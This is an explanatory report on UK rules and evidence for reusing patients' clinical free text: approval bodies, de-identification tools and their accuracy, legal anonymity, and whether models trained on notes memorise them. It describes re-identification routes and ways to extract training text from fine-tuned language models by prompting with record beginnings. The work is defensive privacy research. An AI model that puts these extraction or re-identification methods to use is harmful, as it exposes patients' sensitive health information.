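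The Information Commissioner does not license projects and cannot lift the duty of confidentiality. But the Commissioner can investigate, order an organisation to stop using data and impose fines. When a trust consults the Commissioner about a high risk, it should normally receive written advice within eight weeks, or 14 in complex cases.

Informal advice can have a large effect. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a government service that supplies GP data to researchers, used to collect and release de-identified free text. Jones and colleagues report that it stopped in 2013 on advice from the Commissioner's office and destroyed its catalogue of free text.

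NHS England's Advisory Group for Data reviews requests for the national data that NHS England holds. The cardiology project would go to the group only if the team wanted to link the letters to, for example, national records of deaths. The group sends its comments to NHS England's senior information risk owner, the executive responsible for data risks, but cannot refuse a request. NHS England's *AGD minutes 8th May 2025* (2025) record comments sent to that executive about a registry of people with an inherited cancer risk. The group's terms of reference require a representative of the executive at every meeting, according to NHS England's *AGD minutes 4th June 2026* (2026). NHS England's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) record that the group also received updates on Foresight, the national model trained on coded data.

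### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

Approvals differ most when an outsider needs to read identifiable notes. For a UK-wide registry of thymus cancers, CAG treated the Scottish and Northern Irish patients as outside its remit, so section 251 support covered only the English and Welsh hospitals.

| Nation | Using identifiable notes without consent | Main panel for national or combined data | Opt-out |
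|---|---|---|---|
| England | Section 251 support, after advice from CAG | Advisory Group for Data, which advises NHS England | National data opt-out |
| Wales | Section 251 support, after advice from CAG | Review panel of the SAIL Databank | Through the GP, for SAIL only |
| Scotland | No equivalent statute; boards judge the public interest | Public Benefit and Privacy Panel | No national opt-out for hospital notes |
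| Northern Ireland | 2016 Act, unusable until regulations exist | Governance board of the Honest Broker Service | No national opt-out for hospital notes |

Scotland's Public Benefit and Privacy Panel considers requests for national data or data from several health boards. It weighs the benefit to the public against the risk to privacy and can refuse. Unlike section 251 support, its approval does not protect a board from a claim for breach of confidence. For letters from a single board, the board's Caldicott Guardian or the committee of a regional safe haven (the Scottish term for a secure data environment) usually decides. In a Scottish version of the cardiology project, it would be best for NHS staff to check the 500 letters.

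In Wales, the SAIL Databank at Swansea University holds linked, de-identified records for research. An independent panel reviews every proposal, but Jones and colleagues note that research on SAIL's anonymised data does not need ethical approval. SAIL does not receive patients' names. In the Welsh genetics project, for example, the genetics service planned to send patients' identifiers to Digital Health and Care Wales, the national NHS technology body, and the test data to SAIL. The technology body would replace the identifiers with an anonymous code and send that to SAIL, which could then match the test data to its other records. The researchers still needed section 251 support because they would see identifiable information while preparing the files.

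This works well for tables but not for letters, so SAIL chose to have software inside the NHS extract medical terms from the letters and to receive only the resulting structured data. A team that wanted whole letters for fine-tuning could not use this data.

Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service supplies de-identified data to approved researchers. For now, the cardiology team there would need patients' consent before its data scientist could read the original notes. Without consent, the health trust's staff would have to do that work.

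### The 2020 proposals for free text

None of these bodies had rules specifically for clinical text when Jones and colleagues published their position paper in 2020. They reviewed UK law and official guidance and found nothing specific to free text. They also examined 51 published studies that used UK patients' free text and interviewed staff at four databases. They held a workshop for 44 text-mining researchers and a public event in London for about 50 people, and consulted an 18-member public panel in Swansea.

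The published studies were often vague about approvals. Of the 13 that did not use an established database, seven described a local ethics process. The vagueness may reflect poor reporting rather than poor practice, according to the paper. Its study was also small, lasted only a few months and did not include the clinicians who write the notes.

They made seven recommendations:

- regulators should issue clear guidance on reusing free text;
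- patients should get better information about where their notes go and how to opt out;
- researchers should publicise their uses of free text and the results;
- developers should improve de-identification and study how its accuracy relates to the risk of identifying someone;
- researchers should use de-identified text only in accredited secure environments, unless a thorough review supports its release;
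- journals and data providers should require a statement of the approvals behind each study;
- the NHS and government should explore a bank of notes donated by patients for developing software.

The first recommendation has led to the most visible work, though not yet to guidance from a regulator. DARE UK's *SAFETEXT* (2026), the charter of a working group in a national programme on sensitive data, still lists the lack of unified protocols as a problem. Two of the 2020 authors, Goran Nenadic and Elizabeth Ford, help to lead the group, whose members include staff from the medicines regulator, NICE and several NHS trusts. The group planned a protocol covering each project's purpose, the de-identification method, how the data controller should test a sample and what to do if an identifier turns up.

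DARE UK's *Putting the protocol to the test* (2026) reports that more than 80 people discussed a draft in Brighton in June 2026. They raised concerns about the different legal bases in the four nations, the cost for secure environments and the difficulty of indirect identifiers. The group aimed to have a first guide by the end of September. At the conference that followed, a panel was still asking who should approve the protocol so that others would adopt it. Until that was settled, a trust's data protection officer could cite the guide but could not require a project to follow it.

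Progress on the rest is mixed. Researchers have followed up the fourth recommendation with a study, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*. Secure environments have become the usual place for this work. OneLondon publishes a list of projects with plain-English summaries, a regional version of the publicity the paper recommended. The bank of donated notes is still an idea. When the SAFETEXT group wrote its charter, it had made only initial contact with a data donation service.

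### Are the checks slow and duplicated?

Rutter complains that health data have been locked in "fragmented systems, governed by different processes". She runs the partnership of NHS and university bodies in Cambridge that helps to deliver the Eastern England environment, so she has an interest in promoting it as the remedy. But published approvals support part of her complaint.

The thymus cancer registry, based at Guy's and St Thomas', had to apply to CAG twice, once for research and once for managing services, because research and other uses have different decision-makers. The same four members considered both applications in March 2025. They asked nearly identical questions, received the same survey of 33 patients and carers, and recommended five years' support for each. The Oxford bowel cancer registry also had to apply again for non-research work, although its data flows had not changed.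 The repetition had no obvious benefit for patients.

Measured times are harder to find. A study of cardiac arrest in kidney patients received ethics approval on 26 June 2024 and section 251 support 85 days later, on 19 September, according to *Incidence and Outcomes of in-Hospital Cardiac Arrest and Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. The study used registry data, not notes. The gap was at least 11 weeks for the cystic fibrosis project. But a lung screening trial got its ethics opinion on 24 March 2025 and CAG's recommendation the same month, because CAG had already reviewed the application and was waiting for the ethics committee. These gaps include the time applicants spent answering questions but exclude the months a trust may take before and afterwards. CAG held 18 full meetings in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Confidentiality Advisory Group meetings and minutes* (2025),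 so waiting for the next meeting explains a few weeks at most.

The best argument for separate checks is that reviewers look for different faults. In one application to NHS England, the section 251 letter covered contacting approximately 50,000 patients, but the data request would have let NHS England identify more if recruitment fell short. According to NHS England's *AGD minutes 3 April 2025* (2025), the Advisory Group for Data noticed the mismatch and said that any significant increase in the number would have to go back to CAG. CAG could not have caught this from its own letter. This supports having a second reader for the final documents, but not asking the same people the same questions twice.

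One way to reduce repetition is to approve a database once and let its access committee approve each project. *Building ADMISSION*, which covers a research programme on hospital patients with several long-term conditions, describes such umbrella approvals for records from Birmingham and Newcastle. Each hospital still had its own ethics and CAG approvals, although the same ethics committee in Derby reviewed both databases.

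Language models are already being built this way. Goldsmith and others at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust developed a system that drafts parts of discharge summaries from patients' records. They worked in the trust's secure environment under an ethics approval with a 2021 reference number, and the trust's security and data protection offices also approved the work. Umbrella approval saves time, but the ethics committee may have considered the database before anyone proposed using a language model with it. The access committee then has to recognise when a new project carries a risk that the ethics committee did not consider, such as a fine-tuned model reproducing a patient's letter.

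## How reliably can identifying details be removed from notes?

Many projects depend on removing identifying details before researchers see the notes. In tests on hospital text, the best software finds about 95% to 99% of the names, dates and numbers it looks for, which is close to what a clinician finds by hand. In a large collection of notes, the software still misses many of these details. Most of the tools also leave indirect identifiers in place.

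### One sentence, five methods

Suppose a later clinic note about Mrs Ellery contains this sentence:

> Mrs Ellery seen at St John's 14/4 with son Daniel, ?Parkinson's since fall at station reopening, on apixaban, d/w Dr Frost bleep 4471.

Here "d/w" means "discussed with", and a bleep is a hospital pager. A typical tool is meant to remove the patient's name, the hospital, the date, the son's name, the doctor's name and the pager number, and to keep the disease and the drug.

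The oldest method uses rules and lists. One rule might remove any two numbers separated by a slash, which catches "14/4" but also deletes "4/5", a common way to record muscle strength. A list of first names catches Daniel, but a list of surnames may miss the unusual name Ellery and delete "Parkinson's" when it refers to the disease. The hospital can also search the notes for the patient's name, taken from her record, but that won't find Daniel or Dr Frost. The pager number stays unless somebody has written a rule for it.

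A trained tagger learns from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. For each word, it estimates the probability that the word is a name, a date, another kind of identifier or none of these. It can use context, so it might remove "Frost" after "Dr" but keep "Parkinson's" in "?Parkinson's", because a question mark often comes before a possible diagnosis.

Developers can make a tagger more cautious. *Validating transformers for redaction of text from electronic health records* (Kraljevic, Shek and colleagues, 2023) describes AnonCAT, a tagger built on MedCAT, which has a setting that reduces the "none of these" probability by a chosen fraction. If the tagger gave "Frost" a probability of 0.55 for "none of these" and 0.45 for "name", it would keep the word. If the setting cut the first figure by 30%, to 0.385, "name" would have the higher figure and the software would remove the word.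 The setting also makes the tagger delete more harmless words.

A general language model can remove identifying details without being trained on labelled notes. The user gives it instructions and the note, perhaps with a few worked examples. Some systems have the model rewrite the whole note with the identifiers blanked out. Others have it list only the identifiers, which ordinary software then finds and deletes. Listing is safer because a model that rewrites a note can also change other parts of it.

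Hybrid systems combine these methods, usually by removing anything that at least one of them flags. A rule might catch the date and the pager number, a tagger the hospital, and a language model the three people. This misses fewer identifiers, but it also combines the wrong deletions made by each method.

Software can also replace the details it finds with realistic fakes, a method researchers call "hiding in plain sight". The note would then begin "Mrs Hartley seen at Queen's 2/5 with son Peter". If the tool misses Dr Frost's name, a reader can't easily tell that it is real. To keep the order of events, the software can move all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. But the date of the station's reopening is public, so anyone who recognised the event could work out the shift and correct all the other dates in Mrs Ellery's record.

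### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of identifiers that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its deletions that were identifiers. Suppose a note contains six identifiers, and a tool removes four of them (Ellery, St John's, 14/4 and Daniel) but also wrongly removes Parkinson's. Its recall is four out of six, or 67%, and its precision is four out of five, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two by dividing twice their product by their sum, which gives 0.73 here. A perfect tool would score 1.

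F1 gives recall and precision equal weight, but missed identifiers and wrong deletions do different harm. A missed name can expose a patient, and nobody can take back text that other people have copied. Deleting a drug's name by mistake exposes nobody but can spoil the research. If a tool deletes "apixaban" from Mrs Ellery's notes, researchers studying the drug's side effects will leave her out. If it deletes every mention of Parkinson's, a researcher may conclude that the clinic has no patients with the disease. A hospital choosing a tool should therefore look at recall and precision separately.

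### The Oxford comparison

In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (2025), Kuo, Soltan and colleagues tested nine models on 3,650 records from one group of NHS hospitals. The records were radiology reports and histopathology reports, which describe tissue samples. Two clinicians labelled the identifying details, which made up about 17,500 of the 480,000 words.

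Four of the models were built for de-identification: Microsoft's Azure service, AnonCAT and two openly available taggers. The other five were general language models, which the team tested with zero, one, five and ten examples. The table gives results for one clinician and six of the models.

| Reader or model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 98.6% | 96.7% | 0.977 |
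| Microsoft Azure service | 95.0% | 92.8% | 0.939 |
| AnonCAT, after local tuning | 85.0% | 97.8% | 0.910 |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% | 0.898 |
| GPT-3.5, ten examples | 80.7% | 85.6% | 0.831 |
| Phi-3-mini, ten examples | 90.4% | 29.7% | 0.448 |
| Gemma 7B, ten examples | 90.5% | 2.1% | 0.041 |

AnonCAT has a higher F1 score than GPT-4 but missed about twice as many identifiers, so a hospital that chose between them on F1 alone would pick the tool that left more identifying details in the notes.

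The smaller language models mostly failed by deleting too much. Llama 3 8B found 99% of the identifiers, but about nine in ten of the words it removed were not identifiers, and some were diagnoses or symptoms. High recall alone is therefore not enough to show that a tool works well, because deleting every word would also remove every identifier.

Some models also invented text. Gemma added a "prior trauma-related injury sustained one month back" to one record, and it translated others or added advice on treatment. With five examples or fewer, Phi-3 and Llama inserted comments on the task or long runs of punctuation. The researchers read 50 outputs from each model at each setting and found no invented text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or the four purpose-built models. Invented history may harm research more than a deletion, because nothing in the text shows where it was added.

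The study's main weakness is that only 31 of the 6,901 names in the records belonged to patients, too few to measure recall for them. The Azure service's 95% therefore mostly reflects how well it found doctors' names, dates, reference numbers and hospital departments. That result may not hold for discharge letters, which may name the patient and her relatives several times. The language models also date from early 2024 or before, and current ones are far more capable, so the ranking is probably out of date.

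Other findings are likely to remain true for longer. GPT-4's F1 was 0.949 on general histopathology reports, which follow a template, but 0.672 on X-ray reports of bones and joints, where doctors write more freely and some fractures are named after people. When the team tuned AnonCAT on 365 local examples, its recall for phone numbers rose from 24% to 99%, because it learned the format of the hospital's extensions and pagers. But its recall for names fell from 98% to 79%. The researchers suspect it lost some of what it had learned before.

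Kuo and colleagues also consider what accuracy is acceptable. They point to MIMIC, a widely used collection of American hospital records, whose de-identification method had a recall of 94.3% on a test set. Several tools in the Oxford study came close to or exceeded that figure. This is a useful precedent, but it doesn't show how many patients somebody could identify from what the software missed, which the Oxford study didn't measure either.

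### Why tools need local tuning

AnonCAT had done better in London two years earlier. Kraljevic and colleagues trained it on records from King's College Hospital and then tuned it separately at Guy's and St Thomas' and at University College London Hospitals. Two people at each site labelled documents, 3,116 across the three sites, and the team held back a fifth from each site for testing. Recall was 99% at King's, 99% at Guy's and St Thomas', and 96% at University College.

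The third result is based on very little text. University College contributed 140 documents, so the test set had about 28. Roughly three in ten of the words the model removed as names from that test set were not names.

The researchers corrected the labels by rechecking disagreements with the model, as other MedCAT projects do. In about 90% of the labelling mistakes, the annotator had overlooked an identifier. Rechecking disagreements cannot find identifiers that both the annotator and the model missed, so true recall may be a little lower than the published figures.

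The results before tuning are more informative for a hospital thinking of buying such a tool. At Guy's and St Thomas', the AnonCAT model trained at King's found 99% of names but only 74% of dates of birth and 52% of hospital numbers, presumably because the formats differed from those at King's. Philter, an American rule-based tool, found every date of birth and hospital number there but only about half the postcodes and phone numbers, and only 37% of what it removed was identifying. After local tuning, AnonCAT found essentially all the hospital numbers. The researchers say that 150 to 300 labelled documents are enough for this tuning.

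Accuracy can also decline after a hospital installs a tool. In *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned*, an Edinburgh-led paper on free text in Scotland, Casey, Dunbar and colleagues (2025) compared an existing commercial system's output with labels made by people. Its F1 for dates and CHI numbers (Scotland's patient identifiers) had dropped to 80%, against a target of more than 95%. Staff had changed their document templates and processing since the system was trained. A hospital therefore needs to keep checking samples for as long as it uses the software.

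### Tools that run inside the hospital

The strongest general language models run on their makers' servers, so a hospital that uses them to de-identify notes has to send out the identifiable text it wanted to protect. Several groups published work in 2025 and 2026 on tools that run on a hospital's own computers, but only one of the three 2026 studies discussed here used UK notes.

Gruber and colleagues in Edinburgh combined 19 rules with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to find identifying details in notes, and tested the system on NHS Lothian's secure computers. They reported the results in the *Book of Abstracts* (2026) of HealTAC, a conference on health text. They compared the system's output with labels on 1,250 radiology reports and 1,250 discharge summaries. In the discharge summaries, adding the language model raised the F1 score from 0.39 to 0.89 for surnames and from 0.71 to 0.90 for dates.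 In the radiology reports, the F1 score for surnames rose from almost zero to 0.96.

The improvement for names looks larger than it is, because the rules searched only for the patient's own name from the record and could not find the names of staff or relatives. The results are also preliminary and rely on one annotator's labels. They still support the case for hybrids, since the model can use context that would take many rules to describe. In the abstract's example, "John" in "St John's Hospital" is not a patient. The tool needs two powerful graphics processors, which a large trust or university could afford.

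Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested a similar hybrid on American notes with fake identifiers. The system runs on a single graphics card and returns nothing if any part fails, so a user cannot mistake a half-cleaned note for a finished one. On nursing notes, one version found 98.9% of identifiers, but only about 54% of its deletions were correct. Another version, without the trained tagger, found 96.5%, and 83.2% of its deletions were correct. A hospital could choose between them according to who will see the text.

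Burkin also had the language model check its own work. The model rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers in the notes, while precision rose by only three points. A second check by the same model is therefore a poor substitute for having a person check a sample.

The third tool is a small tagger trained on 4,470 Dutch-language notes from Antwerp University Hospital in Belgium. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tagger found 98.9% of identifying text in 300 other notes from the hospital and removed only 0.24% of the rest. Qwen3 8B, a general language model running locally, found 84.2% and took more than three hours to process the 300 notes, while the tagger took 18 seconds on the same hardware.

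On notes from a Belgian general practice, the tagger's recall dropped to 87.0%. A version trained only on invented notes did better there, at 90.3%, but worse on the hospital notes. The researchers also built an English version with a British profile, but they tested it only on synthetic text, so its score of about 99% is weak evidence of how well it would work on real British ward notes.

Hellemans and colleagues also try to preserve clinical meaning when they replace details. Their software keeps more precise ages for young children, because changing "two months old" to "0 years old" would remove information a paediatrician needs. It treats "May 2023" as a range of dates, so a shift of ten days gives "May/June 2023" rather than an invented exact day. About 3% of dates and ages in the hospital notes still came out wrong when the software had to find them itself.

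Local tools can reach high recall where developers have tuned them to the text. No published test has yet shown which design works best on a broad sample of British discharge summaries and clinic letters, which often contain patients' names.

### How small errors add up

A tool with 99% recall can still miss some identifiers in a collection of notes, because the collection contains many of them. The following calculation illustrates this. It assumes that the tool's errors are independent, so that missing one identifier makes it no more likely to miss another.

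If each note has five identifiers, a tool with 99% recall has about a 95.1% chance (0.99⁵) of finding all five, so about 4.9% of notes will still contain at least one. A patient with 40 such notes has 200 identifiers. The tool has about a 13% chance of finding all 200, which leaves about an 87% chance that at least one remains in the patient's record.

| Recall | Notes that keep at least one identifier | Chance that one survives in a patient's 40 notes |
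|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 4.9% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 18% |

A tool with 99% recall would miss about 500 identifiers in the 10,000 discharge summaries from the earlier example, assuming five identifiers per summary. That assumption may well be too low. In the Scottish samples that Casey and colleagues labelled, 2,000 discharge summaries contained between about 6,000 and 31,000 first names and surnames, depending on the region. The highest figure is an estimate from a fifth of the records.

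Errors are not independent in practice, because a tool that misses an unusual surname in one letter will probably miss it again in the next. If a tool made exactly the same errors in every one of a patient's notes, the risk for that patient would stay at 4.9%, however many notes there were. For most tools, the risk is somewhere between the two figures. Repeated errors affect fewer patients, but they may leave the same name in throughout those patients' records.

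An identifier left in a note doesn't always reveal who the patient is, since it may be a doctor's surname or the date of a blood test. But people with long illnesses have the most notes, so they face the greatest chance that an identifier will be missed, and their records often contain the most sensitive information.

### Clues that are not names

Removing every name and number from Mrs Ellery's notes would still leave her fall at the station, which is an indirect identifier. Casey and colleagues looked for indirect identifiers in about 89,000 discharge summaries from three hospitals in NHS Lothian, covering stays of more than 24 hours in 2022. Software grouped sentences with similar meanings. The researchers reviewed the groups, picked out those that might carry a privacy risk and read the summaries they came from.

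They found six kinds of indirect identifier:

- unique diseases or medical events
- social circumstances
- places and organisations
- mental health
- contact with the police
- crime

Identifying details often occurred together. When one appeared in a patient's record, others tended to follow in later reports, so the risk of identification grew over time. The patient's age and number of hospital visits also affected this risk. Mrs Ellery's summary already includes a unique event, a place and her family circumstances, and each new letter could add more.

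The study was exploratory, and it shows what indirect identifiers look like but not how many patients have them or how many patients a stranger could identify. Measuring that would be difficult because people disagree about what counts as identifying. The annotators who marked ordinary identifiers for the same paper disagreed about whether the occupation in "the police found the patient" mattered for privacy. In one region's discharge summaries, the agreement score between annotators was only 60% for first names and 38% for ages. When annotators disagree, a tool's score against their labels is also uncertain.

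Language models may help, because they can recognise when a sentence describes something unusual. *Evaluating LLMs' Potential to Identify Rare Patient Identifiers in Patient Health Records* (2025) reports that a model could find such passages, but many of those it flagged were false alarms or did not make anyone identifiable. For now, such a model could give a human reviewer a list of passages to check. Letting it delete every flagged passage would make the notes much less useful, since researchers often want to study rare diseases and social circumstances.

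### What the UK Biobank exposure showed

The best recent British evidence that someone can be identified without a name comes from coded data, not notes. UK Biobank supplies researchers with health and genetic data on half a million volunteers. In March 2026, the Guardian reported that researchers had accidentally posted some of this data on GitHub, a website for sharing computer code. UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal notices to have files taken down, according to Rocher and Morley in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people.

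Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that a newspaper tested whether a person could be found in the published data. A volunteer gave a reporter their month and year of birth and details of a major operation, and the reporter used these to find the volunteer's hospital diagnoses.

UK Biobank replied that the data contained no names, addresses, exact dates of birth or NHS numbers. It accepted that it could never completely rule out identification, but said that anyone attempting it would need specific matching information that they knew belonged to the person. It said the Guardian had such information.

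UK Biobank has a point, because the test involved one person, who cooperated and was known to be a participant. It doesn't show how many others a stranger could identify. But many people know roughly when a relative, colleague or former partner was born and when they had a major operation. Someone with those two facts might learn all the patient's other hospital diagnoses in the file, including ones the patient had told nobody about. Newspapers may have reported both facts about a well-known person.

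In April 2026, UK Biobank found de-identified participant data for sale on a Chinese consumer website. The site removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The campaign group medConfidential argues in *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* that the risk extends to other patients, because many organisations receive the same kind of linked NHS hospital data.

Notes would probably be easier to match to a patient than these codes. A coded record might show a fracture on 3 March. Mrs Ellery's summary also gives the station, the occasion and the son who lives with her, and any one of these could identify her to somebody who knows the family.

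### When are notes anonymous in law?

Whether notes are anonymous in law depends on the means of identification that people are reasonably likely to use, so a tool's recall does not settle the question. The main guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) dates from 28 March 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The ICO is reviewing it because of the 2025 Act, so details may change.

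The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* says the risk of identification must be "sufficiently remote" but need not be zero. A hospital should consider the cost and time identification would take and the technology available, including likely developments. It can ignore purely theoretical possibilities. It should check whether someone could single out one person's records or link them to other information.

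To judge whether patients can still be identified from the notes, the hospital has to imagine a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify somebody in the data. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records, and can question people who may know more. The ICO's list of possible sources includes local newspapers, social media and AI chatbots. Intruders might be journalists, stalkers or estranged partners. For valuable data, the hospital should also consider people who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law.

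Suppose a trust removes every name, date and number from Mrs Ellery's summary but leaves in her fall on the platform at the station's reopening. In an afternoon, an intruder could search for stations that reopened that spring, find a local news report of an elderly woman's fall and ask in Alderby who she was. The intruder would then learn about her possible memory problems and her son Daniel's treatment for alcohol dependence. A former partner of Daniel's might have a reason to read the summary and would not need to search to work out who it described.

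If the trust changed the passage to "admitted after a fall", the intruder could only guess, because many women of her age have falls. The ICO does not treat an educated guess as identification, even if it is right. Identification requires a degree of certainty that the information is about one person and not another.

This test can therefore lead to a different conclusion from a recall score. A summary that still contains Dr Frost's name may not identify the patient, although it remains personal data about Dr Frost. The software may also remove everything on its list and leave a summary that still identifies Mrs Ellery.

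A trust cannot apply the test by hand to 10,000 summaries. For large collections, the ICO suggests a more general assessment, such as how likely it is that at least a few people could be identified. The assessment also depends on who receives the text. Published notes need the strongest protection because the trust can't get them back. If a small group of approved researchers uses the notes in a secure data environment, the assessment takes the controls there into account. The trust should repeat the assessment as technology and public information change, because a news report or a better chatbot could alter the result.

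### Why the hospital's own copy stays personal data

Pseudonymised notes are personal data for anyone who holds the extra information that links the notes to patients. The ICO's *Pseudonymisation* describes the technique as a way to reduce risk, not to avoid data protection law.

When a hospital de-identifies patient notes, the copy it holds is almost always still personal data, because the hospital has to keep the originals to treat its patients. Destroying the key that links codes to names would not change this, since almost any unusual phrase in the free text can be used to find the original note. Someone at the trust could type "station reopening" into the hospital's search system and find Mrs Ellery's original summary in seconds.

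Notes that a cloud provider handles as the trust's data processor are also personal data, even if the provider has no means of identifying anyone. The same is true of notes held by a university that is a joint controller with the trust.

Section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller that de-identified them. There are defences, for example for journalists who reasonably believe they acted in the public interest, and for people who reasonably believe they had the patient's consent. Researchers may also test whether de-identification works, if they mean no harm and report any success to the organisation responsible, within 72 hours where feasible. The offence may deter an approved researcher who could lose their career, but it will do less to deter an anonymous person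 who has downloaded a leaked file.

### Anonymous in whose hands?

The case is harder when a university receives pseudonymised notes from a trust, has no key and acts as an independent controller. The notes are personal data for the trust, but whether they are also personal data for the university has long been disputed.

The ICO has generally taken the view that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The legal news site Mondaq reports that in 2012 the ICO went further, advising that disclosing pseudonymised data was not a disclosure of personal data, even if the sender kept the means to re-identify people. The current guidance keeps the general view, so notes may be anonymous for the university if it has no access to the key and no reasonably likely way to identify anyone.

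According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, rejected this approach. The Board's view is that the data remain personal for everybody if anyone holds the key. The firm also complains that the ICO's guidance contains contradictory statements, so a careful reader may still be unsure what a sender has to do.

The practical argument for the ICO's position is that many of a controller's duties make little sense for a researcher who can't identify any patients, and so can't write to them or find one person's record on request. The position also gives organisations a reason to keep keys separate. The argument against it is that the risk of identification can rise after the notes are shared. A university may be unable to identify anyone today but later receive another dataset, hire someone from the hospital or suffer a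 leak. If the law had stopped applying when the notes arrived, it would not protect patients from that later risk.

The courts have moved away from a single answer to whether data are personal. In *SRB v EDPS*, the EU's highest court held that whose point of view matters depends on the circumstances of the processing. That is difficult to reconcile with a rule that data which are personal for one holder are always personal for everyone. EU rulings made since Brexit do not bind British courts, but judges can take them into account.

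In *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2026), the Court of Appeal ruled that a retailer had to protect data from which it could identify its customers, whether or not a thief could do the same. The case concerned a cyberattack in which, in many cases, the attackers got only card numbers and expiry dates, from which they could not identify the cardholders. The retailer had argued that it had no duty to protect such data against people for whom they were not personal. The judges pointed out that ransomware, which locks an organisation out of its own files, can harm people even if the attacker never learns who they are.

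The case concerned the Data Protection Act 1998, but the law firm HSF Kramer expects the same reasoning to apply under the UK GDPR. If so, a trust would have to protect its de-identified notes as personal data, even against attackers who could not link them to patients. The ruling covers only the security duties of an organisation that can identify people, so it does not settle what duties the university has if it cannot identify the patients.

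A trust that shares de-identified notes would be wise to treat them as personal data in its own hands, whether or not they are personal data in the university's. The ICO expects both organisations to assess the risk of identification. If the university later finds that it can recognise Mrs Ellery, it has to tell the trust and treat the notes as personal data from then on.

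## Can a trained model reveal what was in a patient's notes?

Sometimes it can. In tests, models trained on American patients' notes have reproduced names, dates and whole passages, and one model revealed that particular patients had HIV or had had an abortion. Other models revealed almost nothing. Much depends on how often the same text appears in the training data and what the questioner already knows about the patient.

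### Why models memorise

During training, a model can learn to predict most words from general patterns, without retaining any one note. But no general pattern predicts that Mrs Ellery fell at the reopening of Alderby station, so the model can predict that sentence well only by retaining something from it.

A rare detail that appears once in the training text usually has little effect on the model, but repetition strengthens that effect. Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so the fall might appear in a dozen of Mrs Ellery's letters. A team with a small set of notes also tends to train the model on them several times, which repeats every detail.

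Larger models can retain more text. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared two sizes of Meditron, a medical model trained partly on public clinical guidelines. They gave each version the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a guideline and checked whether it continued with at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original. The version with 7 billion parameters did so in about 10% of tests, and the version with 70 billion in about 22%.

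Memorised text can also survive later training. Of the guideline passages that the smaller Meditron reproduced before or after fine-tuning on medical exam questions, between 62% and 87% were reproduced both times. A hospital that adapts a model trained on notes to a harmless new task should therefore not assume that this removes the notes.

### Copying text, detecting membership and inferring facts

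Reproduction means that a model writes out text from the notes it was trained on. Researchers measure it by counting long runs of words that match those notes. The count can overstate the harm, because a line such as "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath" appears in thousands of records.

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. It can work because models tend to assign slightly higher probability to text they trained on. Learning that a record was included may reveal little if the data came from a whole hospital, but it would reveal the patient's diagnosis if the data came only from an HIV clinic.

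Attribute inference is an attempt to learn an unknown fact about a patient. This is harder to measure, because a model can produce the right answer without having memorised any patient's notes. Somebody who knows that Mrs Ellery takes apixaban could use a model that was never trained on her notes to infer that she probably has atrial fibrillation. A good experiment therefore compares patients in the training data with similar patients outside it.

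Researchers often score both kinds of inference by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. For a diagnosis, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

### An early test on American hospital notes

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a hospital could safely release a model trained on identifiable notes. The researchers trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, on about 1.2 million notes on 27,906 patients from MIMIC-III, an American collection. Because the collection is de-identified, they inserted invented patient names.

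Given a patient's name, the basic version of BERT ranked that patient's likely diagnosis codes with an AUC of 0.61. Ranking the codes by how common they were gave 0.93, so an attacker would have done better with the hospital's published statistics than with the model. Putting the patient's name in every sentence of the training notes barely changed the model's score. A more advanced test, in which BERT generated text, was inconclusive.

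These findings are reassuring about BERT but don't generalise far beyond it. Only about 10% of the notes mentioned the patient's name, whereas a British clinic letter usually opens with it. The paper also warned that models designed to write text might memorise more. It advised researchers to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

### Fine-tuning on records from Yale

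The warning about models that write text was justified. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They left the identifying details in so that they could measure what the model retained. They then prompted the model with the start of each record and compared the output with the original.

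Across 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 identifying details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some matter less than others, since a name may belong to the doctor who signed the report.

When the prompt included 50 tokens of the record, 2.3% of outputs contained a copied run of 30 tokens, compared with 28% when it included 500. But Llama 3 produced such matches in 7% of the 500-token tests before it had trained on any Yale records, presumably because notes use standard phrases and are repetitive. Training on the records probably accounts for the other 21 percentage points.

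The person running this test already had the beginning of the record. Someone could get that from a partial leak, but most people who might want to know about a patient's health have none of the notes.

### What someone could learn from an appointment letter

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic starting points. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, with three passes over 378,035 identifiable notes from 192 American family practices. The notes described 26,948 patients, all of whom had at least one sensitive diagnosis.

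The team then tested what people with different amounts of prior knowledge could learn from the model. For each of six diagnoses, the team compared 200 patients from the training data with 200 others of similar age, sex and number of notes. In the table, the gap is the part of the AUC that comes from patients having been in the training data.

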